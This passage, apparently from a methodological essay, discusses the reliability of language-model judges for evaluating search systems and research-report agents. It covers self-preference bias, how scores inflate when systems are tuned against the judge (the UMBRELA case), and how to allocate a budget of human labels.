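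*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carterette and Soboroff showing that, in search evaluation, systematic annotator errors can change a ranking even when agreement on individual labels stays high. It also cites a study by Bailey and colleagues, which found that annotators with different levels of expertise were not interchangeable.

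Mohtadi and colleagues tested whether judges have the same weakness. They told six language models to take on roles such as subject expert or evidence checker, and compared the results with those from a standard prompt. The overall ranking of search systems stayed much the same with the larger models but was less stable with the smaller ones. The changes were concentrated in certain types of system, especially those built on neural networks or language models, so a few systems can move a long way in the ranking even when the average correlation is high.

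For research reports, the most obvious risk is that a judge prefers its own model family. *PRIMEAPE* found preferences of 5 to 11 percentage points, which would be enough to reverse many close comparisons. Labels from one system's reports can't reveal this, so the annotator has to read reports from every system being compared, preferably on the same questions and without knowing which system wrote each one.

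### What happens when systems use the judge

A ranking may also stop being valid because developers respond to it. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that retrieving documents and evaluating the results are the same problem, because a search system and a judge both predict which documents are relevant. If a language model provides the relevance labels, a system's score measures how closely it agrees with that model. If a better system found relevant documents that the model had overlooked, they would count as errors.

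In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) tested this objection on data from TREC 2024. Upadhyay and colleagues had earlier found a tau of 0.89 between rankings from a judge called UMBRELA and those from people. They concluded that the judge could replace human labelling and that having people help it brought no clear benefit.

Clarke and Dietz replied that weak systems, which are easy to tell apart, had raised the correlation. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so the judge and the annotators ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because people had labelled only 27 topics. Rankings from two groups of people might also differ more among the best systems than over the whole list. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the judge.

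Clarke and Dietz's stronger evidence comes from systems that used a language model judge to order their results. Clarke's team had entered one such system deliberately to exploit automatic evaluation, and it ranked 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment. Clarke and Dietz then simulated reordering every system's results by UMBRELA's judgments. Tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and became negative among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

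Reordering the results with UMBRELA improved the systems according to the human labels, but using UMBRELA inside the search systems also made it a poor judge of them.

The running example shows how both can be true. Suppose agent A's drafts are sufficient 65% of the time and agent B's 40% of the time. The judge passes 70% of A's drafts and 54% of B's, so it ranks them correctly. Now both developers have their agents write new drafts until the judge passes one, and submit only that draft:

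| | Passed by the judge | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| A, first drafts | 70% | 65% |
| B, first drafts | 54% | 40% |
| A, selected drafts | 100% | 86% |
| B, selected drafts | 100% | 68% |

Both agents have really improved, but the judge no longer distinguishes between them. The old calibration labels don't help, because they give the judge a specificity of 71%, and its specificity on the submitted reports has fallen to zero. Using them in the sensitivity-specificity correction would put both agents at 112%.

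Soboroff allows an exception to the circularity objection for a judge that has more information about the right answer than the systems do. Some judges of research have this advantage. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had rubrics based on a scientist's conditions, and the one in PaperBench had detailed rubrics for each paper. Such a judge does more than compare one model's guess with another's, but it loses the advantage if developers train their systems on the rubrics.

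Soboroff also says that anyone with a good judge of relevance would use it as the search system. This objection is less convincing for research reports. Judging the relevance of every document already produces a search result, but a judge that can recognise a missing cost estimate may not be able to produce a correct one. The objection still partly applies, because developers can use the judge to choose among drafts, as in the example.

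A third reply is to make the human labels the target, as Kim proposes, and use the judge only to make the estimate more precise. If people label a fresh random sample of each agent's submitted reports, prediction-powered inference gives 86% for A and 68% for B, apart from sampling error. Because the judge passes everything, it no longer reduces the number of labels needed, but the estimates aren't biased. The danger is therefore greatest when researchers check a judge once and then rely on it alone.

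None of these replies removes the limit set by human labels. Soboroff points out that a human answer key also limits the performance it can measure, because a system loses points when it is right and the annotator is wrong. This may already matter in search, where *Variations in Relevance Judgments* found that the best systems could no longer be distinguished from human annotators. Once systems are about as reliable as the person labelling their work, one person's labels can't show which system is better, and a project needs more annotators or some way of correcting the labels.

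*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023), which predates most of these studies, describes a range of arrangements between fully human and fully automated labelling. In one, people and models each do the parts they are good at. Saving labour is a large part of the appeal. Faggioli and colleagues report that labelling more than 86,000 documents for one TREC test took over 700 hours, or about 30 seconds per document. If labelling a research report took ten hours, 700 hours would produce 70 labels.

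### Three ways to spend 200 human labels

Suppose a project has 2,000 hours for reading research reports, enough for 200 readings. It could have one annotator read 200 reports, have two annotators read the same 100, or have one annotator read 140, with the other 60 readings used for second labels and adjudication. The intervals below combine the labels with the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 reports and assume the rates of agreement from the running example.

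| Plan | Interval for the share of sufficient reports | Evidence about the labels | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reports once | ± 5 points | None | How many reports would this annotator pass? |
| 100 reports twice | ± 7 points | Agreement on 100 reports | Would another qualified person give the same labels? |
| 140 reports once, 60 readings for checks | ± 6 points | Agreement on 40 reports, 20 adjudicated | Are the labels correct enough to rely on? |

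Reading 200 reports once makes sense when only one person's standard counts, as with the hospital's research director. It also gives the most information about the judge. With about 70 insufficient reports instead of 35, the interval for specificity narrows from 55–84% to 60–81%. A project that compares two systems could label 100 reports from each, but the interval for the difference between them would still be about plus or minus 13 points if it used the labels alone.

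Having two people read the same 100 reports is better for a published benchmark, whose users will want to know whether the scores depend on who did the labelling. The project would then have two scores for the judge, one against each annotator. The estimate of the share of sufficient reports would be slightly less precise, which seems acceptable if nobody yet knows whether the rubric works.

The mixed plan suits a team that has to act on the reports and is worried about mistakes in the labels. A second annotator could read a random 40 of the 140 reports without seeing the first annotator's labels, which would probably produce about five disagreements. A senior reader could then use the remaining 20 readings to check those five reports and a random 15 of the 35 agreements, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the senior reader found mistakes in three of the 15 agreements, the team would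 know it had a serious problem, although the true error rate among the agreed labels could be anywhere from 7% to 45%. If the senior reader found none, up to 20% of the agreed labels could still be wrong.
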